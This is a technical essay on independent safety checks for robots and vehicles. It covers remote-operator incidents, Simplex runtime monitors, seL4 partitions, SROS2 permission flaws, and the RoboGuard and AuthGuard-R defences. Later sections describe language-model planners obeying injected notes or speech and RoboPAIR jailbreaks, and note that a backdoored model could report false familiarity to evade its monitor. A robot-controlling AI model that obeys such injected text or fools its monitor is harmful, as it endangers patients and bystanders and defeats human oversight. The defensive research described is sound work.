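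The remote agent was only permitted to answer a question, but the answer could send the car past a stopped school bus. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says the car refuses suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. That check may have worked correctly in Austin, since the road ahead could have been clear. The wrong answer gave the car false information that changed which traffic rule it followed, much as a false position from an object tracker can misdirect a robot that is working as designed. A stricter rule would let a remote agent tell the car to keep waiting, but would require more than one person's answer to cancel a stop signal that the car may have detected.

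*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This is a fair criticism. The report also suggests that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or seen outdated images because of a slow connection, but neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, while the workers the report identifies as lacking US licences were overseas. Waymo gives a typical delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which should matter little when both the car and the bus are stationary. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't explain the agent's answer.

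Waymo cars had passed school buses before because of a software fault that didn't involve remote agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, traces the problem to a rule that told cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other vehicles' movements, and some cars then wrongly calculated that they were blocking a bus and drove on. The rule, like Tymshare's compiler, had become dangerous because of a change elsewhere. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

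Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025 so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over moving out of the bus's way. However, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now reviewing whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after it. The Austin case suggests one reason such an update might fall short, since changing the priority of two of the car's rules does not help if a remote agent tells the car that no bus is signalling.

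### A person driving from another city

Tesla told Markey that, besides giving advice, its remote operators may lock and unlock doors, change the destination, restart the system and, as a last resort, drive the car. An operator can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and then drive at no more than 10.

Electrek (2026) uses Tesla's filings with the regulator to describe three crashes with a remote operator in control. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, so the safety monitor in the car requested help. The remote operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The third crash happened in Houston. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

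Tesla had authorised these people to drive, so strong authentication would not have prevented the crashes. The company's listed conditions for remote driving include a good connection, a healthy vehicle and limits on speed and acceleration, but none concerns what is in front of the car. The speed limit still helps, because a car at 9 miles per hour has about 5% of the kinetic energy it would have at 39 miles per hour, the speed in the Tempe crash. Tesla described these limits in March 2026, and they may not all have applied in July 2025, but both recorded speeds were below the stated maximum.

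The builder of a delivery robot probably needs to let a remote worker move it when it gets stuck. The worker will often do so when the robot's own view of its surroundings has failed, and the worker's camera view may also be poor. A bumper switch or scanner that can stop the robot during remote driving would protect people from both problems.

### The accidents and the attack

In the older accidents, designers had removed or weakened a check for understandable reasons. AECL wanted to avoid duplicating protection, Uber wanted to prevent false alarms, and Boeing wanted MCAS to work at lower speeds. The Triton attackers also benefited from a check that was not in use. They had to write specialised software for one model of safety controller, but the controller's key switch had already been left in the position that allowed reprogramming.

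The cases differ most in how well redundancy helps. Suppose each of an aircraft's two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will be wrong on

(1/100,000)² = 1 flight in 10 billion

so comparing them is an excellent defence against accidents. The calculation means nothing if an attacker can change both readings over the same network. That is why an independent shutdown needs protection from reprogramming as well as its own wiring.

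These systems also differ in whether they can stop safely. The petrochemical plant and the radiotherapy machine both had a safe state, though entering it meant some loss of production or treatment. An airliner in flight has no such state, so Boeing had to limit what the software could do and leave the pilots able to overcome it. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, except in places such as a lift doorway or in front of a fire exit.

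### Few cases, and mostly bad endings

These few cases, most of them well known because people died, can't be used to estimate how often misplaced trust leads to harm. Many machines must have run for years without a second check and never hurt anyone, but nobody publishes investigations of them. Accidents that a good interlock prevented are also rarely recorded, though the Therac-20's blown fuses are an exception.

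A long record without accidents may be weak evidence that such faults are absent. Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the chance of a fatal crash were one in 50,000 trips, the chance of seeing one in 1,000 trips would be only about 2%. A single crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the example shows why 1,000 uneventful deliveries would not establish that a hospital robot's checks are adequate.

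The accidents also had many causes, and this account covers only those that concern trust between components. The Lion Air investigators listed 89 findings, according to Bellamy. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that their nine contributing factors included missing entries in the maintenance log as well as the single sensor. A specialist in pilot training or maintenance could draw equally sound lessons from the same report. Still, some findings are hard to dismiss as hindsight, because the manufacturers later restored the missing check.

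The selection problem is worse for attacks. The Triton intrusion was discovered after the plant shut down, and a more careful attacker might have left the safety controllers altered without anyone noticing. Near misses can be just as hard to find. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin incident because the school bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A hospital corridor may have no camera, so if a robot opens the wrong door and nobody walks through, the only evidence will be whatever the robot and the door recorded.

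## Tests of independent limits on motion and energy

After the Therac-25 overdoses and the Tempe crash, the companies added or restored a check that didn't depend on the faulty software. A robot builder can include one from the start by treating the planner as untrusted and using a separate device to limit how fast, how hard and how far the robot can move, whoever issues the command. A speed cap of 1.5 metres per second applies whether a command for 3 metres per second came from a model's mistake, a misleading sign or a stolen password, so the builder doesn't have to predict which will occur.

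### Inside a safety controller

A safety controller does very little, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It reads a few sensors, such as a laser scanner, a bumper switch and a speed sensor on each wheel. Without access to the AI model's plan, it compares the readings with stored limits and stops the robot if any reading is out of range.

A single wire, chip or relay can fail without anyone noticing, for instance when a relay's contacts weld shut, so builders duplicate the channels. An emergency-stop button opens two separate contacts, two processors read them, and either processor can stop the motors. The processors also compare their results and stop the robot if they disagree. Duplication works best against random faults, because two channels running the same program share its bugs.

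The usual way to stop a motor for safety is a function called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching current through the motor's coils in a rotating pattern. Safe torque off blocks the switching through a circuit that the drive's ordinary software doesn't control, so the motor cannot produce torque whatever speed the motion controller commands. It does not brake the motor, so a rolling robot coasts, and a raised arm drops unless a mechanical brake holds it. Many machines therefore brake under control first and remove the torque a fixed time later, even if the braking failed.

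Other quantities besides speed are worth limiting. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, which tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. A mobile robot's kinetic energy depends on its load as well as its speed. A 60 kg robot that takes on 60 kg of cargo has to slow from 1.5 to about 1.06 metres per second to keep its energy at 67.5 joules, so the safety controller must either weigh the cargo or assume the heaviest load.

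The battery needs another independent circuit because none of these limits protects it. This circuit disconnects the charger when a cell is too hot or too full, regardless of the charging command.

### How much room a stop needs

If the safety system takes *t* seconds to react and the robot then brakes at *a*, a robot moving at speed *v* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the results are

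at 1.5 m/s: 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 m

at 3 m/s: 0.30 + 2.25 = 2.55 m

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance. A scanner that covers only one metre past a corner is therefore enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Solving the formula for speed gives the robot a limit of 1.81 metres per second at such a corner.

The slower robot takes 0.85 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.28 metres in that time. The robot has to start reacting when they are about 2 metres apart to avoid touching the person while it is still moving.

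### When stopping causes the harm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. A humanoid needs torque in its legs to stay upright, so safe torque off makes it fall. Suppose a humanoid weighs 40 kg. If its centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about

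40 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules

which is about three times the energy of the 60 kg delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second.

The survey recommends moving the robot to whatever state carries the least risk in the circumstances. A humanoid might crouch before its motors lose power, and a robot lifting a patient might lower the patient first. A delivery robot in a lift doorway should roll clear. These actions all need working motors and software that can control them during the emergency, so the backup is more complicated than a relay and harder to trust.

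### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is a way of supplying that backup. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, and it now suits neural networks for the same reason: the main controller can be as complicated as anyone likes, because safety doesn't depend on it. It works in five steps:

1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
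2. A monitor predicts the robot's state one step later if it obeys.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the robot safe from that state.
4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over at once.
5. The main controller gets control back after the robot has had time to settle.

The backup must take over while recovery is still possible. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls an action unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would lead to a state from which the backup cannot guarantee safety. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a wall at 1.5 metres per second and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The robot needs 0.71 metres to stop and travels 0.15 metres between checks, so the monitor must intervene if the gap is under 0.86 metres. At 3 metres per second, this threshold rises to 2.85 metres.

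The backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A delivery robot's backup could pull over to the side of the corridor and stop, even if it couldn't navigate to the laboratory. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the main controller could be a human pilot instead of software, so the same monitor could supervise a remote driver.

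*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that proving a backup controller is always safe can be difficult. It proposes a design that stays safe even if the backup is incorrect. Builders still have to trust the module that chooses between the main and backup controllers.

### Simplex on a pavement

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied the method to a wheeled robot delivering parcels along a pavement 2 metres wide. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The main controller was a neural network, and the backup steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and kept the speed at or below 0.5 metres per second.

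To find out when the backup could recover, the researchers simulated it 1,190,700 times from different positions and angles on random paths. In the region they judged recoverable, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres. It took up to 12.45 seconds to settle, so they made the main controller wait that long after each takeover. They also trained a second network badly on purpose, to give the monitor something to catch. Each controller then drove a simulated course with sharp corners 30 times:

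| Controller | Furthest from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Badly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Standard ROS 2 controller (Regulated Pure Pursuit) | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

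Simplex kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, which even the fully trained one had broken without Simplex. But both exceeded the predicted 0.681 metres, because the sharp corners created situations that the random paths had not included. The 1-metre limit is also generous, since it treats the robot as a point. If the path runs down the middle of the pavement, a robot 0.936 metres from the path has one side over the edge unless it is less than 13 centimetres wide.

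Simplex made the robot much slower on this course. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels about 6 metres during a wait of 12.45 seconds, and the straight sections were only 7.5 and 10 metres long. The fully trained network with Simplex was hardly faster than the backup alone, and the standard controller was nearly twice as fast while staying within the limit. On a gently curving course, the network lost almost no speed because the monitor rarely if ever intervened. For this task, Simplex looks more useful for testing learned controllers safely, which was the researchers' main aim, than for improving deliveries. The researchers also ran the badly trained version on a real robot, but measured its performance only in simulation.

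### A rover with its monitor out of reach

A monitor is no use if an intruder can rewrite it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided one computer on a small rover into two virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. One ran the neural network and had the camera and the internet connection. The other had the laser scanner, the monitor and the only connection to the motors, so the network could request a speed but could not send it directly to the wheels.

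Every 100 milliseconds, the monitor checked the distances ahead and to the sides. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The rover stopped in time when it was driven at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle.

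The researchers then imitated an attack by doubling the network's output, which raised the speed it could request from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved and came too close to the walls, but the monitor slowed it and it finished the course without hitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that this might not count as a proper cyberattack, and they report example runs but no success rate.

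The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused constant false stops. The researchers made the side zones smaller, partly because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. The monitor was supposed to restrain the network, but its settings depended on the network staying within that speed, which it no longer did in the simulated attack. The rover got through at 2 metres per second, but the test does not show that the side zones would have been large enough at 3.

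Both teams also simplified the prediction step. Jäger and colleagues replaced it with a margin of 5 centimetres, the furthest their robot could travel between checks. Nesti and colleagues, who also tested Simplex on a balancing pendulum, say prediction is needed to guarantee the pendulum's stability. They left it out because time and computing power were limited, and saw no failures in their experiments.

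### HACMS: partitions with proofs

The strongest evidence about keeping intruders away from critical software comes from aircraft. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that hired attackers had taken over the original helicopter software within an hour.

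The engineers divided each aircraft's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, into partitions. A small operating-system kernel called seL4 kept the partitions apart. It uses capabilities, the unforgeable references that Hardy preferred after the Tymshare incident. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two properties that seL4's developers proved, with a computer checking every step. No component can ever gain more access than the initial policy predicts, and no component can alter data unless the policy allows it. These proofs cover one particular system, so the undecidability result of Harrison and colleagues does not rule them out.

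Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) compares two flights of a quadcopter under attack. The attackers got into the camera's partition over Wi-Fi. With the unprotected software, they found the encryption keys in memory, replaced them, locked out the operator and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". With the new software, they searched for the keys but found only blank memory. They then ran a program that copied itself until the partition crashed. The camera stopped working, but the operator kept control and restarted the partition within seconds.

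The attackers had all the helicopter's code and documentation, and the organisers gave them root privileges in the camera partition. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight with people aboard. A rogue maintenance device also planted a virus in the data recorder's partition, and from there the virus tried to fold the camera away. This attack had worked on the original software, but this time the virus could not reach the camera.

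Another attack on the helicopter got past the partitions, but a limit on motion stopped it. In one flight mode, the helicopter circles whatever the camera is pointing at. Boeing's engineers altered the camera software to report a false target, a mountain just outside the permitted area. The kernel let these messages through because the camera is meant to report targets. The camera could therefore change the flight path without permission to send flight commands, much as an object tracker can steer a robot. A separate geo-fence, which checked the helicopter's position and velocity, put the helicopter into a holding pattern before it crossed the boundary. The false target could still have steered the helicopter within the boundary.

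Robot builders would do well to combine formal proof with runtime monitoring, which is still uncommon. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found limited integration of the two in all four fields they surveyed, including vehicles and robots.

### What the proofs assumed

DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. This is too strong. The kernel's developers say that the tools did not provide an overall proof of the system's security, and that the link between their theorems and the analysis of the whole aircraft remained informal. The proofs also left out several things:

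- faults in the hardware, including attacks that corrupt memory by exploiting its physical design
- leaks through timing, where one partition learns something from how long another takes
- weaknesses in the encryption, which the designers assumed was correct and strong
- radio jamming, which the designers considered impossible to prevent.

The proofs also depend on the processor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists the full chain of proofs as current for one ARM design, and a shorter chain for a variant that supports virtual machines. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel chip. The flight is therefore good evidence for the design and the care taken with the code, but it did not test a kernel with the full chain of proofs on that hardware. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, which Cofer and colleagues accepted because the mission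 computer separated it from the outside world.

They also assumed that an authorised user may send any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. That assumption makes sense for a military commander but not for a hospital, where a nurse's login should not let them drive a robot into a wall. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticises the programme for not considering how seemingly harmless commands could cause a failure.

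To rebuild the quadcopter's software this way, the team rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA. On the helicopter, however, it left the camera software largely unchanged and confined it. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission inside a seL4 partition, in a simulation connected to real hardware. A hospital robot's language model could run in a similar partition, but confinement alone would achieve little if the partition could still send any velocity command.

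### What the rules require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the installation around it. The new edition makes requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporates the earlier guidance on robots working beside people, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. It does not cover hospital delivery robots, though their builders can use parts of it.

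The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) has wider scope and the force of law. A 2023 correction set 20 January 2027 as the date it starts to apply, but the European Commission proposed amendments in 2025, so builders should confirm the date and wording in the current consolidated version. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and machines must keep evidence of interventions in that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

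Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems is not binding. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and recommend human oversight and a way for the equipment to keep operating safely when the AI fails. This advice is consistent with a design in which a language model chooses the robot's task but cannot control the emergency stop.

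### Sensors, settings and harmless movements

An independent limit depends on the quality of its measurements. Nesti and colleagues used a laser scanner for their monitor and a camera for the neural network, because a scanner measures distance more directly. But scanners have blind spots too. The rover's monitor also ignored everything more than half a metre above the floor, which was reasonable for such a low rover. A delivery robot as tall as a person would need those readings to avoid the edge of a table.

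The monitor also trusts its stored settings. Suppose someone changes the braking figure from 2 to 4 m/s². At 1.5 metres per second, the monitor then calculates a stopping distance of 0.43 metres and waits until the wall is that close. The real brakes are no better than before, so the robot hits the wall at

√(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.28) ≈ 1.06 m/s

with half of its original energy. A wet floor that halves the real braking does similar damage without any tampering. The builder can guard against both by testing the stop regularly on the actual floor and comparing the measured distance with the calculated one. Changing the settings should require a physical action at the robot, although a switch left in the wrong position defeats that protection, as it did in the Triton attack.

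Anyone who can trigger the stop has some control over the robot. A person who knows what the scanner reacts to can use a cardboard box to keep a delivery robot stopped in a corridor. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce these unwanted stops but increase the risk of a collision, so the builder has to decide which matters more in each place.

Even a perfect limit on motion would not stop the delivery that the false notice redirected. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that dependable control cannot determine whether anyone authorised the goal.

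## Tests of permission checks on messages, plans and updates

Unlike a speed limit, a permission check can block an unauthorized trip to the pharmacy, if it receives the command while the command still includes a sender and a destination. Builders can place such checks on the messages between a robot's programs, on the plans an AI model proposes, and on the files that change the robot's software.

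### Certificates and topic lists

SROS2 is a set of tools for turning on ROS 2's security features. The robots' owner sets up a certificate authority, which holds a secret signing key. The authority gives each program a certificate that links the program's name to its own key. It also signs a permissions file listing the topics (ROS's word for message channels) that the program may publish to or read from. When the program joins the network, the middleware checks the signatures and then blocks the program from every topic that isn't on the list.

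This would fix the problem of the unprotected bus that let a voice service drive the wheels. The voice service's list of permitted topics would contain only the one for recognised words, so the middleware would block any velocity command from the service.

The list sometimes applies to more than one program. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that builders can load several ROS 2 programs into one process, where the programs share one identity in the middleware. If a builder puts the voice service and the navigation program together, the middleware can't distinguish between them, and the voice service regains access to the velocity topic.

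*SROS2* (2022), which describes the tools, says that they generate the signed files but leave the developer to write the policy, which lists what is permitted. A developer who drafts the policy by recording what a working robot does will also permit any recorded connection that should not have been there.

A valid certificate also does not make a message true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that SROS2 protects data only after they enter the protected software and does not verify that they match the robot's physical state. An object tracker with a valid certificate can still report a false position and steer the robot that relies on it.

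### Old permissions that still worked

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for flaws in SROS2 itself. They reduced more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code to 23 functions that control communication between programs, and described these in a formal language. They then used a model checker, which searches a model for states that break stated rules, to test this description against six requirements drawn from the ROS 2 threat model. They assumed that the attacker controlled one robot in a fleet and had its genuine certificate, but could not forge another or break the encryption.

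They found four flaws in all three ROS 2 versions they examined:

- After the owner issued a narrower permissions file, a robot could go on presenting the old one, because its signature was still valid.
- ROS 2 loaded permissions only when a program joined the network, so a program that refused to restart kept its old rights.
- The default settings signed some traffic without encrypting it, which let an eavesdropper work out which programs used which topics.
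- Permissions files in official example projects revealed other programs' access in readable text.

In a simulated airport, the old-file flaw let a robot control doors outside its assigned zone. A server assigned cleaning robots to one zone at a time and gave each robot access to that zone's topics, including the ones that operate its automatic doors. A malicious robot saved its expired files until it had permissions for every zone it had cleaned, then closed doors to block the other robots. Each file was correct when the owner signed it, but nobody meant the robot to hold them all at once.

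The researchers also tested three real TurtleBots in a copy of a warehouse system. Forged position reports made the server plan bad routes for another robot. With its own obstacle avoidance off, that robot drove into walls and other robots. Turning on this independent limit prevented the collisions, but the robot stopped working and could not finish its job.

*secure sros2* (2022), the study's website, says that the researchers repeated each attack 100 times, and that ROS 2's development version gained certificate revocation in July 2022. Revocation lets an owner cancel a certificate before it expires. According to Deng and colleagues, the change provided instructions for doing this by hand but no complete automatic solution. They doubt that the two flaws involving old permissions can be fully patched, because an owner cannot constantly monitor every robot over an unreliable network.

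In the researchers' own defence, each sender encrypts a message for chosen recipients, and each recipient checks the sender's key against a list from the owner. The attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same robots with this defence in place. The defence sensibly takes the decision away from the robot whose rights the owner wants to reduce, but the recipients then need an up-to-date list.

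Xia, Gao and Shi have since described other weaknesses, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, that let an attacker gain privileges or extract information when several parties share one ROS 2 system. SROS2 is still much better than an open bus, because an attacker needs a certificate to exploit the flaws involving old permissions but only a network connection to use an open bus.

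### Delay and adoption

*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay from encryption and signature checks on wired and wireless links, though in a medical monitoring system. They added a roughly fixed delay to each message. The increase was noticeable for 32-byte messages and mattered less for large ones, where transmission took most of the time.

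A standard ROS velocity message contains six numbers of 8 bytes each, or 48 bytes, so security adds proportionally more overhead to it than to a camera image. The effect of the extra delay on safety depends on how far the robot travels during it. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot moves 1.5 millimetres for each added millisecond, so a delay of a millisecond would be a poor reason to leave authentication off a delivery robot. A fast control loop has less time to spare, and its builder should measure the delay on the robot's own computer.

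Inconvenience seems to be a bigger obstacle. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often skip security because of the work of configuring SROS2 and managing certificates. In a project that ended in 2023, the US research institute SwRI found that many ROS 2 tools became difficult to use with security on.

There seems to be no public count of robots that run with SROS2 enabled. Inspectors found open middleware in robots from Unitree and Ghost Robotics, so some well-known products have shipped without this protection, but it is unclear how many. Since 2025, ROS 2 has also fully supported Zenoh as an alternative to DDS. SROS2 relies on DDS's security features, so a builder who switches to Zenoh has to work out what will provide the same protection.

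### Limits inside the middleware

SROS2 controls which programs may send velocity commands. An AI model with permission can still send a bad command, or send a good one too late. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee et al.) argues that the middleware is the best place to catch both errors.

The argument rests on a failure that no single part of the robot would detect. A learned model takes too long to compute a steering command that would have been safe if it had arrived on time. A filter that checks steering accepts the command. The scheduler, which allocates processor time, records only a late task, and the network carries an ordinary message. By the time the wheels turn, the command no longer suits the robot's position. The middleware handles the message, its timing and its transmission, so it could combine these facts, although other parts of the system have better information about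 each one.

They propose three mechanisms. The first would check every output before publication and accept it, drop it or replace it with the last accepted value. The second would reserve processor time and network capacity for the model. The third would hand control to a tested backup when conditions fall outside those in which the model works, much as Simplex does.

The proposal's sample settings file limits forward speed to 1.5 metres per second, allows 8 milliseconds for computing and 2 for transmission, and gives an expected rate of 100 commands a second. At that rate, the two allowances use up the whole 10 milliseconds available for each command. The file also sets a maximum score for how unfamiliar the model's situation is, and the backup takes over if the score goes above it.

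That score is a weak point because the model produces it. A model with a hidden trigger could rate everything as familiar while sending harmful commands. To protect against an attacker, a separate monitor should produce the score.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the middleware cannot observe some failures, such as a network card sending large messages ahead of small ones. Their design enforces the limits in the file without checking whether they are right. It would also miss a program that writes directly to the motor cable, and it cannot determine from a speed whether the robot is going to the correct ward. They did not build a prototype, so they did not measure how much delay the check would add at 1,000 commands a second. The case for combining the checks is good, but this one should supplement a separate safety controller, since an intruder with root privileges on the robot's main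 computer could probably turn off the middleware's limits.

### Repairing unsafe plans

A plan still names rooms and objects, so a check on the plan can apply rules about them. Some of the researchers who built the jailbreaking program RoboPAIR also built RoboGuard, a defence of this kind.

RoboGuard uses a second language model to turn general safety rules into exact ones for the robot's surroundings. This model receives the rules and the robot's map, and *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* says that the system isolates it from hostile user input. It writes its answer in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. If the map shows a fire exit in region 7, for example, the rule "do not block exits" could become

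always not (*stopped in region 7*)

An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed plan against these rules. If the plan breaks one, the program changes it as little as possible to make it comply, so the robot can often continue with its task. The survey reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%.

The comparison follows fixed logic, but a language model writes the rules it applies, so protection can vary with that model even when the logic is correct. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tested this by using RoboPAIR to attack robots in office settings. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the rule-writing model reasoned step by step before answering, and 12.8% when it did not. Without that reasoning and with more random answers, the rate rose to 25.7%.

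RoboGuard also depends on the map. If the map omits the fire exit, the model lacks the information to write a rule about it. A repaired plan can also be safe without doing what the user asked, so a robot that repairs plans needs a separate check that the new plan still fits the user's request.

### A signed errand

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava proposed in September 2026, provides that check. The proposal starts from the example of the hospital robot that reads a false notice and takes medicine to the wrong nurse station.

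Before the robot leaves, software turns the operator's request into a structured errand. In the example, the robot may carry package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, through the public corridor, using its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver it elsewhere. The operator reads, confirms and cryptographically signs this version. The signature also covers the robot's identity and a single-use number, so a stronger robot cannot use the errand and nobody can rerun it later.

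The AI model then plans the delivery. A translator puts each proposed action into a standard form with separate fields for the type of action, the object, the destination, the speed and so on. Each field keeps its provenance, which determines what it may change:

| Source | Permitted effect |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change the errand |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
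| Trusted position estimate | Update the robot's current state |
| Text seen by the camera, nearby speech | Describe the surroundings |
| AI model | Propose actions |

Let *M* be the signed errand, *s* the robot's current state and *t* the time. These determine a set of authorised actions, Π(*M*, *s*, *t*). The robot carries out an action *a* only if

*a* ∈ Π(*M*, *s*, *t*) and *a* is safe in state *s*

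The set of permitted actions changes during the errand, so an action the robot may take before collecting the package can be forbidden after delivery. A separate safety gate checks whether the second condition is met.

When the camera captures the notice, the model proposes driving to Station 103 instead of 101, and the route passes the safety gate. AuthGuard-R compares the destination with the signed errand and rejects the plan. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new errand for Station 103, which replaces the old one. The robot therefore doesn't have to judge whether the notice is genuine, but a member of staff has to respond before the robot can move the medicine.

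The researchers first tested 11 unauthorised actions chosen to be physically safe. A safety gate alone allowed all 11, but adding AuthGuard-R stopped them all. The combined system also accepted seven legitimate actions. Seven are too few to show that it would rarely obstruct staff, since a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate action in ten would still have a 48% chance of accepting seven in a row.

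Two language models then received a legitimate errand along with an untrusted message meant to change details such as the destination, the object, the permitted area or the speed. The messages imitated camera text, speech or printed notes. In half of the trials the wording followed fixed templates, and in the other half another model rewrote the message after each response.

| Planner | Wording | Planner followed the change | Gate refused |
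|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate refused all 109. Haiku resisted most kinds of change but accepted a substituted object in all ten fixed-wording trials, so a model that does well on average can still fail consistently on one kind of change. The gate made the same kind of comparison whichever model had produced the action.

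The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the 109 actions were variations on a few kinds of change that the gate's program refuses by construction. The test used no robot, simulator or ROS 2 system. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, and both planners are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the share of injected changes they followed can't be assumed to hold for a robot using a current model. The useful result is that a fixed comparison stopped deviations that a working safety gate would allow.

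### What a correct gate guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the general principle as a theorem. Suppose a model proposes an action *a* with parameters *p* and adds some persuasive text *w*. The gate computes

decision = *σ*(*a*, *p*, *c*)

where *c* is trusted context, such as the signed errand and the robot's location. The text *w* does not appear in the formula, so no wording can change the decision. If every action passes through the gate, the model cannot bring about one that the gate denies.

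The proof is short because it assumes strong conditions. The gate must implement its rules correctly, give the same answer to the same inputs, contain no language model, and be the only route to the tools it protects. These are close to the conditions for a reference monitor.

All of these checks can work correctly and still allow an unintended action if the policy is badly written. In an early AuthGuard-R trial, a planner proposed returning to base. The researchers had meant to allow this only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but they had left that condition out of the errand, so the gate allowed the action. Once they added the condition, the gate blocked the same action. It had applied its rules correctly both times. The gate would also enforce an errand that an operator had signed for the wrong station.

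An incorrect estimate of the robot's state is just as harmful, because *c* is one of the gate's inputs. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose software places it in Room 101 when it is really in Room 103. A rule that lets it release a package in Room 101 will then approve a release in Room 103. An attacker who can change *c* can therefore cause a wrong approval without influencing the model. The translator can cause a similar error if it gives two different movements the same standard description.

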